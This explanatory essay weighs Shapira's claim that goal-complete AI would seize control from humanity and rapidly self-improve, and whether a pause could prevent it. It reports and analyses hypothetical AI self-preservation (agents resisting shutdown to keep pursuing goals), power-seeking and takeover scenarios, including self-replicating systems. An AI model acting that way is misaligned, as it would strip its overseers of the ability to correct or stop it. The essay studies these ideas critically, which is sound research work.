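# Would a goal-complete AI take control from humanity and rapidly improve itself, and could a coordinated pause prevent it?

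## What exactly is being claimed?

Since the 1960s, researchers have argued about whether people could keep control of machines that think better than they do. A recent version of this worry concerns goal-complete AI, an AI that can take any goal as input and act effectively to steer the future toward it. Liron Shapira, a tech entrepreneur who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, coined the term in December 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Shapira thinks that if such systems come to exist, humans will most likely lose power, and that one system, or a few that reach an agreement, will improve themselves very quickly. He proposes a pause in AI development as the way to avoid this.

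Shapira's post *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* (2023) mostly argues that AI will end up goal-complete. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and Shapira uses "AGI" and "goal-complete AI" for much the same thing. The forecast that humanity will lose power is a single sentence in the comments, near the end of an exchange with a computer engineer.

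The engineer objected that people who build machines don't give control to a part they can't trust. The designer of one tankless water heater, for example, didn't trust the small chip that ran the heating element, and added a thermal fuse in case the chip left the element on. The engineer expected people to limit AI in the same way, by bolting a robot arm to a fixed mount so that an AI that wanted to betray humanity could affect only what the arm could reach. Shapira answered that people would use goal-complete AI anyway, because it would do such jobs better than narrower systems. The engineer asked whether humans would do anything to stop the models from teaming up against them. Shapira said the details were hard to predict, but that in most scenarios "humans get disempowered and then a single AI fooms", or a small number of AIs agree to split the universe and foom together. ("Foom" is slang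 for a sudden, enormous rise in ability.) Some people were already calling for a pause to prevent this. The engineer thought a pause was unnecessary as long as no goal-complete system held any authority, because people could cut a general system down to a narrow one and give only that one access to the controls.

This is weak support for such a large claim, and the comment contains no argument for the claim's separate steps. But Shapira has since defended several of them at length, and each step has its own literature.

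### A goal in place of a program

The name "goal-complete" comes from an idea in the theory of computing. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. Each table defines a machine that does one job, such as adding or sorting. Turing also showed how to specify a single universal machine that can do the work of all the others. If its tape contains a description of any other machine, followed by that machine's input, the universal machine carries out the same computation and produces the same output. A system that can do this, given enough memory and time, is Turing-complete.

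Electronics took decades to catch up with the idea of a general-purpose computer. The circuits of a 1976 *Breakout* arcade cabinet could play only *Breakout*. Today, microwave ovens and electric toothbrushes both contain general-purpose chips that differ only in the program installed on them.

A goal-complete AI can take different goals as input, much as a general-purpose computer can run different programs. A chess engine can only try to win at chess, but a goal-complete system could be given "win this game" or "get this bill through parliament" and find useful actions for either. Shapira expects AI to converge on this design, much as electronics converged on the general-purpose chip.

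It is less clear whether the definition holds up. A commenter on the post raised the no-free-lunch theorem. If a goal is a function that scores every possible state of the world, then no search method beats blind search when averaged over all such functions, because nearly all of them are noise of the form "atom 1 here, atom 2 there". By that standard, a superintelligence does no better than a random-action generator. Shapira replied that Turing-completeness has the same problem, since most possible programs print near-random strings too long for any computer on Earth to produce, and nobody holds this against the concept. The commenter then asked whether a machine that tries random actions until it happens to reach the goal would count. Shapira conceded that this was a degenerate case, so the definition depends mostly on what "effectively" means.

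In the looser sense that survives, a goal-complete system does much better than chance on a very broad range of goals. Goal-completeness then comes in degrees, and there may be no particular day when the first such system arrives. Shapira's existing example is people, and none of the billions alive has taken over the world, so a system could be goal-complete without being especially powerful.

### The vocabulary

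A model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers inside it that determine the output. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They run the model on huge amounts of data while a procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the outputs score better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. For the largest models, that number has more than 25 digits. Running a finished model takes far fewer operations, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can do it. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time.

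An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work toward a goal over many steps, choosing each action based on the result of the last. Alignment is the degree to which a system tries to do what its developers or users intend. A system that can take any goal as input isn't necessarily aligned, because training might leave it with aims nobody chose, and a user might give it a terrible goal. Superintelligence means AI substantially better than the best humans at all cognitive tasks, which is a much higher standard than goal-completeness.

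Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of the ability to decide its own future. It could happen through a takeover, in which AI systems seize control, or gradually, as people hand over power. Takeoff is the rise of AI from roughly human level to far beyond it, and a fast takeoff, or foom, takes days to months. The usual proposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better.

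### Six links

Taken apart, Shapira's claim comes to this:

1. Goal-complete AI systems will exist.
2. They would seek power.
3. They could take it.
4. They would improve themselves rapidly.
5. One system, or a few by agreement, would end up in control.
6. A pause in AI development could prevent this.

A takeover by goal-complete AI requires all of the first three claims to be true. If the systems seek power but can't take it, their attempts fail, some perhaps after doing great harm, and people can learn from them. If the systems could take power but don't try, the danger comes from whoever gives them their goals.

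Rapid self-improvement requires AI that is good at AI research, which might arrive before AI that can pursue an arbitrary goal. Humans could direct the process throughout. It would make a takeover easier but isn't strictly necessary for one. The speed of improvement also affects how many systems end up dominant. If the leading system doubles its abilities every few weeks, a rival three months behind is far less capable, but if the same progress takes a decade, a three-month gap hardly matters.

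The other claims predict what a goal-complete AI would do, while the claim about a pause concerns what could prevent it. That claim holds only if people can still stop AI development when they decide to, and if stopping in one place doesn't just move the work somewhere else.

"They would seek power" also doesn't specify how many AI systems would do so, and Shapira's newer case doesn't need all of them to. At a conference in Berkeley in June 2026, recorded as Shapira (2026), *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, he argued that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that people won't align the first such systems, and that the eventual equilibrium is lethal even with aligned ones. He drew a comparison with computer viruses, some of which have spread much further than their makers wanted. One system that starts copying itself and making successors might be enough, even if most others behave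 well. That makes the second link easier to accept but the third harder, since the rogue system would face opposition from other capable AI as well as from people.

### Which comes first

In the older version of this story, an AI first improves itself until it is far ahead of everyone, then uses that lead to take over. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person could design still better machines, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher whose writing brought Shapira to the subject, developed the idea in the 2000s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

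Shapira's 2023 comment reverses the older order, with humans losing power before an AI fooms. The exact wording of a forum comment is weak evidence, though, and in a June 2026 livestream, *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira placed the point of no return at the breakthrough after which AI takes over the research, which is closer to the older order. Others also defend the reversed order, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, who holds a version of it. According to a summary of his replies in his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, once people lose control of a dangerous system, it may become scarier surprisingly quickly through recursive self-improvement.

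The order determines what a sceptic has to show. If a takeover can only follow a fast takeoff, then good evidence that AI will improve slowly is also good evidence against a takeover. But if AI could take control before a fast takeoff, much of the danger would remain even if AI improved slowly.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes five ideas that people combine under the word "takeoff". Progress might be fast; it might be discontinuous, meaning much faster than past trends would predict; it might be concentrated in one actor's hands; it might involve explosive feedback, with AI speeding up AI progress; or a particular system might repeatedly improve itself. A takeoff could be fast, for example, but still follow earlier trends, with several companies level throughout. Carlsmith argues that serious risk can arise without any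 of the five, because it depends on whether humans as a group lose power, and many competing AI systems could cause that just as one could. Humans similarly hold power over chimpanzees even though no single human rules the world.

The speed of takeoff still matters on this view, because a slower one gives people time to notice and correct more failures. That lowers the odds of a takeover without ruling one out. Carlsmith thinks it far from certain, especially in a slower takeoff, that AI systems that had done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower everyone. If AI could take control before rapidly improving itself, a ban covering only AI systems that do AI research would miss other systems that could take control.

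### Multiplying the links

To find the chance that a whole chain holds, one multiplies the chances of its links, taking each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Here are some invented figures. Say there is an 80% chance that goal-complete AI comes to exist, a 50% chance that it then seeks power, and a 50% chance that it then succeeds:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20

That is a 20% chance of a takeover. If there is then a 60% chance that rapid self-improvement follows, and an 80% chance that one system or a small coalition ends up in control after that, the probability of the full story is 0.20 × 0.6 × 0.8, or a little under 10%, even though both added steps are more likely than not. Doubts about the self-improvement step lower this last figure but not the 20%, unless a takeover could only happen after a fast takeoff. In that case, the 0.6 would belong in the first product, and the 20% would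 drop to 12%. A pause adds another factor. If it has a one-in-four chance of coming in time and holding, the original 20% falls to 15%.

In 2021, Carlsmith split the argument that AI will disempower humanity by 2070 into six steps. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. A year later he had raised his estimate to over 10%. Using low and high values for each step moved the original result from about 1% to 40%, so the breakdown into steps is more useful than the final figure. Soares split the same argument into three steps, gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, and got 77%.

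Soares also objected that the method invites what he calls the multi-stage fallacy. People want to look reasonably uncertain, so they give each step a probability near 50%. Six such steps yield about 1 in 64 and three yield about 1 in 8, whatever the subject. Because the steps are correlated, avoiding the fallacy requires letting the later probabilities become extreme where they should. For example, if AI systems have already evaded every test and sought power on a large scale, alignment has probably turned out to be hard and institutions weak, so the next failure is much more likely than it looks today.

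A simpler case shows how much correlation can matter. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if whatever defeats one defeats them all.

None of this makes the multiplication wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't assume the steps are independent, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Carlsmith admits that it is hard to imagine those conditions properly. But he also replied to Soares that some arguments do have many parts. For example, the chance that a shark eats you while lightning strikes you, just after you win the lottery, should come out tiny. Where the steps share a common cause, Carlsmith would make that cause a premise and estimate its probability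 directly. He also doubts that all the steps are correlated, since how hard alignment is has little to do with when advanced AI arrives.

The other half of the objection is that a chain of conditions covers only one route to disaster. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the standard terms. In a conjunctive model, disaster requires every condition, so it can't be more probable than the least probable one. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so disaster is at least as probable as the most probable one. Disempowerment is partly disjunctive. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a takeover and, if none happens, a 15% chance that people gradually give up control for good. The total is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15, or 32%. Carlsmith accepts that his own figure is a lower bound for this reason, though he doesn't think the omitted routes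 account for most of the risk. Soares also suggests reversing the exercise by multiplying the probabilities of the conditions for survival. If survival requires twenty years of preparation, fairly easy alignment and a competent research culture, then moderate odds of 50%, 75% and 60% give humanity a 22.5% chance. Carlsmith replied that survival plainly doesn't require all three.

In the summer 2026 interview *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, Shapira put the chance of doom by 2050 at 50%, give or take tens of percentage points. Doom here means that humanity permanently loses more than 99% of the value its future could have had. He did not derive the 50% from a chain of steps. It is compatible with the 2023 comment, which concerned only futures in which goal-complete AI exists. He also gave a 10% chance of a foom, but only for the next year or two.

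## Will AI systems become goal-complete?

### From circuits to programs

Shapira supports the first link with an analogy to electronics. General-purpose chips could take over video games, word processors and spreadsheets because all of these are computations, and films and shopping largely turned out to be computations too. Shapira thinks today's AI tools are still single-purpose, like the *Breakout* cabinet. People use tools to bring about outcomes, so a single engine that takes a description of an outcome and finds the right actions could replace most tools. Shapira adds that natural selection, which has no foresight, has already produced one such engine, the human brain.

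Cost was a major reason electronics moved from custom circuits to general-purpose chips. In 1969 the Japanese calculator maker Busicom asked Intel for a set of custom chips. Intel's engineers proposed a general-purpose processor that would run the calculator as a program, and Intel began selling it in 1971 as the 4004. Once a general-purpose chip has been designed, a company can use it in a new product by writing a new program instead of paying for a new circuit design.

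Something similar has already happened within AI. In the mid-2010s, developers trained separate models to translate text, summarise documents and pick out angry customer reviews. A single large language model can now do all three when instructed in plain language.

The analogy has weak points, though. Turing proved that a universal machine can reproduce any other machine's output exactly, if slowly. Nobody has proved anything comparable for goals. An AI that is good at chess and contract law might still be bad at running a farm, and more time might not help.

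The computer engineer who argued with Shapira on LessWrong objected that AI models fail often, while the logic gates in a chip almost never do. A general-purpose chip takes many more steps than a custom circuit would, but the extra steps do little harm because the gates are so reliable. If gates failed often, designers would keep circuits as short as possible, as they did in the days of analogue electronics. Shapira agreed that an unreliable component specific to goal-complete AI would break the analogy, but saw no reason to expect one.

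General engines can also end up inside narrow products. The chip in an electric toothbrush could in principle run many programs, but it runs only the one installed at the factory. Special-purpose circuits are still used where a single computation matters enough. Bitcoin miners use chips that do nothing but mine, and AI models mostly run on processors built for multiplying large grids of numbers. The history of electronics is therefore a decent reason to expect general engines underneath most AI products, but a weaker reason to expect that people will give those engines open-ended goals.

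### Averaging over every goal

The no-free-lunch theorem seems to undermine the concept of goal-completeness. David Wolpert and William Macready published the version for optimisation in 1997. It concerns a finite set X of options and a finite set Y of possible scores. A goal is a function that gives each option a score, so there are |Y|^|X| possible goals. A search method tries options one at a time without repeats, and may use the scores so far to choose the next option. The theorem shows that every search method, including random choice, does equally well after the same number of tries when results are averaged over all possible goals with equal weight.

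A small example shows why. Each of three boxes, A, B and C, either holds a coin or is empty, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. A player may open two boxes and wants to find at least one coin. Opening A and B fails only in the two arrangements where both are empty, so the player succeeds 75% of the time. Opening A and C has the same success rate, as does any plan that chooses the second box based on what was in the first. Whatever the player finds in A, half of the remaining arrangements have a coin in B and half have one in C, so the first box carries no information about the others.

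Now suppose A and B always match. Only four arrangements remain: all three boxes empty, a coin in C alone, coins in A and B, or coins in all three. Opening A and B succeeds in two of these, or 50%. Opening A and C succeeds in three, or 75%. Picking two boxes at random succeeds about 67% of the time, so a player who knows the pattern can now beat chance.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes essentially this reply in the LessWrong post *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*. The theorem gives patternless goals the same weight as any others, but the world is full of patterns. Objects stay where people leave them, and a medicine that works in one patient often works in the next. The goals people care about also have structure. "Cure this disease" takes three words to state, and a huge number of arrangements of atoms would satisfy it.

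Another problem with using the theorem against goal-completeness is that it applies to a searcher that learns about the goal only by trying options, whereas a goal-complete AI receives the goal as its input. A player who is told which box holds the coin can just open that one. The difficulty for an AI is usually predicting which actions will lead to the result, and the world's regularities help with that.

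A definition of "effectively" therefore has to include a range of goals, a budget and a standard of comparison. Under one workable definition, a system is goal-complete if it does far better than random action on most physically achievable goals that people can state, using no more time and money than somebody would actually spend. The machine that tries random actions forever fails this test because it would exceed any budget.

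Researchers have made the same move in mathematical form. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's general intelligence as a weighted sum of its performance V across all computable environments:

intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight, so patternless environments barely affect the sum. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. But it defines general ability precisely, and the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to it, because the theorem requires equal weights.

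### What a general agent has to contain

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their result is the closest there is to a theorem about goal-complete AI.

The environment in the proof is a set of states, like the squares of a maze, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The probability of each next state is fixed and depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent is a rule that takes a goal and a situation and returns an action. Its chance of success must stay within some margin of the best achievable for every goal in a large set. These goals combine simple ones, such as reaching a particular state, into longer sequences.

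The proof works by giving the agent goals and observing its choices. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate with some unknown probability. The agent can meet its goal either by stepping left and then having the gate open at most 30 times in 100 pulls, or by stepping right and then having it open more than 30 times. A competent agent takes the option more likely to succeed, so its first step shows whether it is acting as though the probability is above or below roughly 30%. Changing the threshold until the agent switches sides gives an estimate of the probability. Repeating this for every state and action recovers a model of the whole environment from the agent's choices alone.

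According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), the error in these estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n measures how much planning the goals require, so goals that need four times as much planning halve the error. The original proof also required a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and an agent that always responds to the same situation in the same way. The 2026 paper extends the result to worlds the agent can only partly observe, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a model.

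An AI that met the theorem's conditions couldn't be just a collection of memorised tricks, so it couldn't be dismissed, as language models often are, as only answering questions that resemble its training data. But the theorem doesn't address whether anyone will build such an AI or whether an existing model comes close, and it doesn't imply that the agent has aims beyond the goals it receives.

The phrase "world model" can also suggest more than it means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use it for several things, including video generators and learned simulators, and that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of an environment. An agent that can reach any square of a maze has a model of the maze, but that model wouldn't help it with politics.

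### Services, tools and predictors

Some researchers think people could have nearly all the benefits of advanced AI without building a goal-complete system. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, made the fullest case for this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report on what he called comprehensive AI services.

Drexler describes AI research and development as a set of tasks, such as proposing and testing designs, that AI can automate one by one. The resulting services each do a bounded job with limited time and resources, then stop. One of these services develops new services for jobs that no existing system can do. The whole collection can therefore come to cover any task at a superhuman level, even though no part of it takes in arbitrary goals and acts on them in the world. To plan a hospital, for instance, one system might draw up designs, another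 look for flaws and a third estimate costs, with people choosing among the results. Drexler doesn't deny that someone could build a general agent, but he argues that people wouldn't need one and that separate bounded parts are easier to inspect.

The engineer on LessWrong reached a similar position from experience with physical products. A Raspberry Pi, a small computer that runs a full operating system, costs about $5, but the engineer had worked on several products that used a microcontroller instead, a much simpler chip that costs $3 less and has less to go wrong. The engineer expected companies to simplify AI in the same way, by freezing its weights and restricting its inputs. For example, a self-driving system might process video of the road one frame at a time and keep only a few numbers between frames, such as the estimated speeds of other cars, so it would have nowhere to store a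 long-term plan. A system that thinks at length before acting is much harder to debug after a crash, because its state at the time was large and opaque.

That is a good reason not to let a general AI control a bus's brakes. But the microcontroller is an awkward example to use against convergence, because even this "narrow" option in electronics had already converged on a general-purpose chip running a program.

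A more recent proposal is for an AI that has no goals in the world and takes no actions there. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, calls this system Scientist AI. Its world model would generate theories to explain data. A second component would use those theories to answer questions and would report how uncertain it is. If asked whether a drug would harm patients with kidney disease, for example, it would return a probability. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a check on agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and the surrounding system would block the action if that chance was too high.

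The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen had argued against relying on systems of this general kind in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool that only gives advice has to wait for someone to read the advice, decide and act. In high-speed trading, a firm would lose business because of that delay. In other fields the delay only raises costs, but waiting for the human takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. Gwern also thought agents would be more intelligent, because thinking well involves making good choices. A system that decides which experiment to run, which document to read or which line of calculation to drop will learn more from the same data and computing power than one that passively takes in what it is given.

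Gwern's prediction has been more accurate than Drexler's so far. The leading AI companies sell agents that edit files, run tests and fix what fails, and they train models specifically to finish such tasks. Drexler was partly right, since people still mostly give these agents bounded jobs. But the same few general models do most of these jobs, whereas his report described a large collection of more specialised systems.

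Another difficulty with Scientist AI is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A short program could use it to find which of a thousand actions would most probably bring about some result, take that action, and repeat. That loop takes an arbitrary goal and acts on it. So even if Bengio's design works as intended, its safety depends partly on who can access it and what they build around it. Shapira's first link holds if even one developer builds a goal-complete system, however many others choose something safer.

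### How far current systems have got

There is no test for goal-completeness as such. The best-known measure of how much work an AI can carry through on its own comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. (For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.) It then runs each model on each task six times and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. One way of writing the curve is:

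p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how steeply success drops off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. If b were 1, the model would succeed on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, and on 20% of tasks four times as long.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the odds on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so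 a two-hour task is more like two hours of work for a freelancer than for someone who knows the code.

When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, the best models had a horizon of about an hour, which had been doubling roughly every seven months. By May 2026 the tasks were becoming too short to measure the best models. METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, then added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the horizon on METR's earlier tasks had been doubling every four months, or growing eightfold each year. If that continued, a 16-hour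 horizon would grow to 128 hours, or about three working weeks, within a year.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. A measured horizon of 16 hours could then mean a true horizon of anywhere from about 7 to 37 hours.

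Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes recent doublings more impressive than some early ones.

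A larger doubt is whether horizons measured on test tasks apply to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam derived the estimates from a separate index of AI capabilities. Some of the tasks staff give to AI may also be impossible for anyone, which would lower the internal figures. Even so, only a very large error could account for the whole gap.

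A 50% success rate is also far below what the engineer would want from anything in charge of a machine. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tests reliability more directly. It has 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

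The questions exaggerate the problem somewhat, since Kelly and colleagues built them from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The questions also tested only single answers, and small error rates matter more over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will finish a 20-step task only 54% of the time. Real agents can often notice an error and try again, which is partly how they manage tasks that take a person a day. Still, the results support the engineer's view that AI lacks the dependable parts that made general-purpose chips so attractive, though they don't show that this will remain true. A developer may well accept an unreliable agent if failures do little harm and the agent can be run again.

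Whether AI systems can achieve a goal may depend more on whether success can be checked than on how long the goal takes. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes many attempts and whatever scored well is strengthened. Epoch AI cautions that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

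METR's newer tasks include some of this kind. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work from Epoch AI, including the two that lead Epoch's overall capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

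Today's best models are already close to goal-complete for a wide range of goals in software and mathematics, but well short of it for goals like getting a bill through parliament. The result of that work takes months to arrive, nobody can score an attempt automatically, and a developer can't run it a million times in training. The gap may be narrowing. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 rate "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. But Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, so an AI could become good at open-ended goals some time before anyone has measurements to prove it.

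## Would a goal-complete AI try to take power?

The definition of a goal-complete AI doesn't specify its goals, so people could give one only harmless goals for as long as it ran. Shapira therefore needs a reason beyond the definition to expect that it would seek power over people.

A goal-complete AI might try to take power for three main reasons. Training might leave it with a goal its developers never intended. A person might give it a harmful goal. Or power might help it achieve a harmless goal, so a system told to cure a disease might try to gain money, computers and freedom from interference. These reasons can combine, since power would also be useful to a system with an unintended goal.

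The easiest explanation to support is that a person gives the AI a harmful goal. AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, so the models are not quite goal-complete for ordinary users, but someone with a copy of the weights can train the refusals away. If an AI took power on a person's orders, the power would usually go to that person. Someone might also tell a system to spread and then lose control of it, as in Shapira's comparison with computer viruses. AI systems would take power without such an order only if one of the other two explanations is correct.

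### Any goal, at any level of intelligence

Bostrom's 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* presents the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else.

A single goal-complete AI would come close to proving the orthogonality thesis, because its users could swap one goal for another without changing its skills. Anyone who accepts Shapira's first link has therefore accepted most of the thesis.

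Some philosophers doubt the orthogonality thesis because they think a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise what is morally right and want to do it. The usual reply is that understanding a value doesn't require sharing it. A good con artist, for example, understands what the victim cares about. But the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Developers don't choose goals at random, and the thesis gives no reason to think that a dangerous goal is likely.

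Instrumental convergence is supposed to fill that gap. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, resist changes to their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. For example, a chess-playing robot would resist being unplugged because it can't win at chess while it is off. Bostrom argued more generally that some instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many kinds of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

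### A fork with more endings on one side

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. A small example shows how it works. A robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, someone switches it off, and that is the only possible ending, A. If it goes right, it keeps running and can choose between two endings, B and C. A reward function is a goal in the form of a score for each ending. Take any three different scores, such as 0, 1 and 3. There are six ways to assign them:

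| Score of A (off) | Score of B | Score of C | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | left |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | left |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | right |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | right |

Going right is best in four of the six. The particular numbers don't matter, because whenever left is best, swapping the scores of A and B makes right best. If the right-hand path led to 1,000 endings, left would be best in only one case in 1,001.

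Turner and colleagues define the power of a situation as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there. Leaving out some adjustments for time, that is:

power(s) = the average, over many reward functions, of the best score reachable from s

If every score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a switched-off robot has a power of 1/2, because it always gets A's score. A robot that can choose between two endings has a power of 2/3, and one that can choose among n endings has n/(n + 1).

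The theorem also covers environments with loops and chance events. Some of its strongest results are for an agent that maximizes its average reward over the very long run. In the video game *Pac-Man*, a player next to a ghost can die immediately by going left, or go another way and still be able to reach thousands of different states. For most ways of assigning scores to those states, such an agent does best by staying alive, even if nobody designed it to value survival.

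In the theorem, "most" means most of the possible ways to shuffle a reward function's scores among the states, with each shuffle counted equally. The no-free-lunch theorem uses a similar equal weighting, and anyone who dismisses it for that reason should be just as wary of treating the power-seeking theorem as a forecast. Turner and colleagues accept that some shuffles are likelier than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage bad power-seeking.

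The theorems also assume a finite world and an agent that always sees where it is and acts optimally, though even superhuman trained systems rarely act optimally. They don't prove that power-seeking agents would harm anyone. The paper only conjectures that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It instead requires the decision-maker to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing some setting can redirect it from one outcome to another. Retargetability is close to the definition of a goal-complete AI. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the idea to trained systems and predicts that, insofar as they optimise the reward function used in training, they will tend to seek power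 for most reward functions.

A lot depends on "insofar as", because training a system with a reward function doesn't guarantee that it will care about that function, or about any goal so clearly defined. Turner later wrote on LessWrong of sometimes fantasising about retracting the original paper, because it might mislead people into thinking that optimal policies are a practical guide to what training produces.

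### Useful for some things, but worth taking over for?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a more limited conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow asks what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to choose, and finds three biases. The agent favours options that leave less to chance, partly because a gamble's value is an average over its possible results, which is rarely the highest value on offer. It also favours keeping its present desires, as Bostrom expected, and options that give it more choices later, much as the robot at the fork does. Gallow finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources or self-improvement, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

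An agent can be biased toward an act and still be very unlikely to do it. If seizing a power station is one of a thousand options and has a 0.1% chance of being chosen, tripling that chance raises it only to 0.3%.

A defender of instrumental convergence can answer that nobody expects an AI's desires to be random. Companies want agents that can carry out long, ambitious projects, and money, computing power and freedom from interruption help with nearly all of these. This is a good answer and needs no theorem, but it makes the danger of power-seeking depend on what people train systems to want, rather than on rationality alone.

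In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, David Thorstad, another philosopher, points to a different gap in the argument. The claim that agents would find some power useful is much weaker than the claim that they would seek enough of it to permanently disempower humanity. For example, a coding agent that asks for access to one more folder is seeking power in the weak sense.

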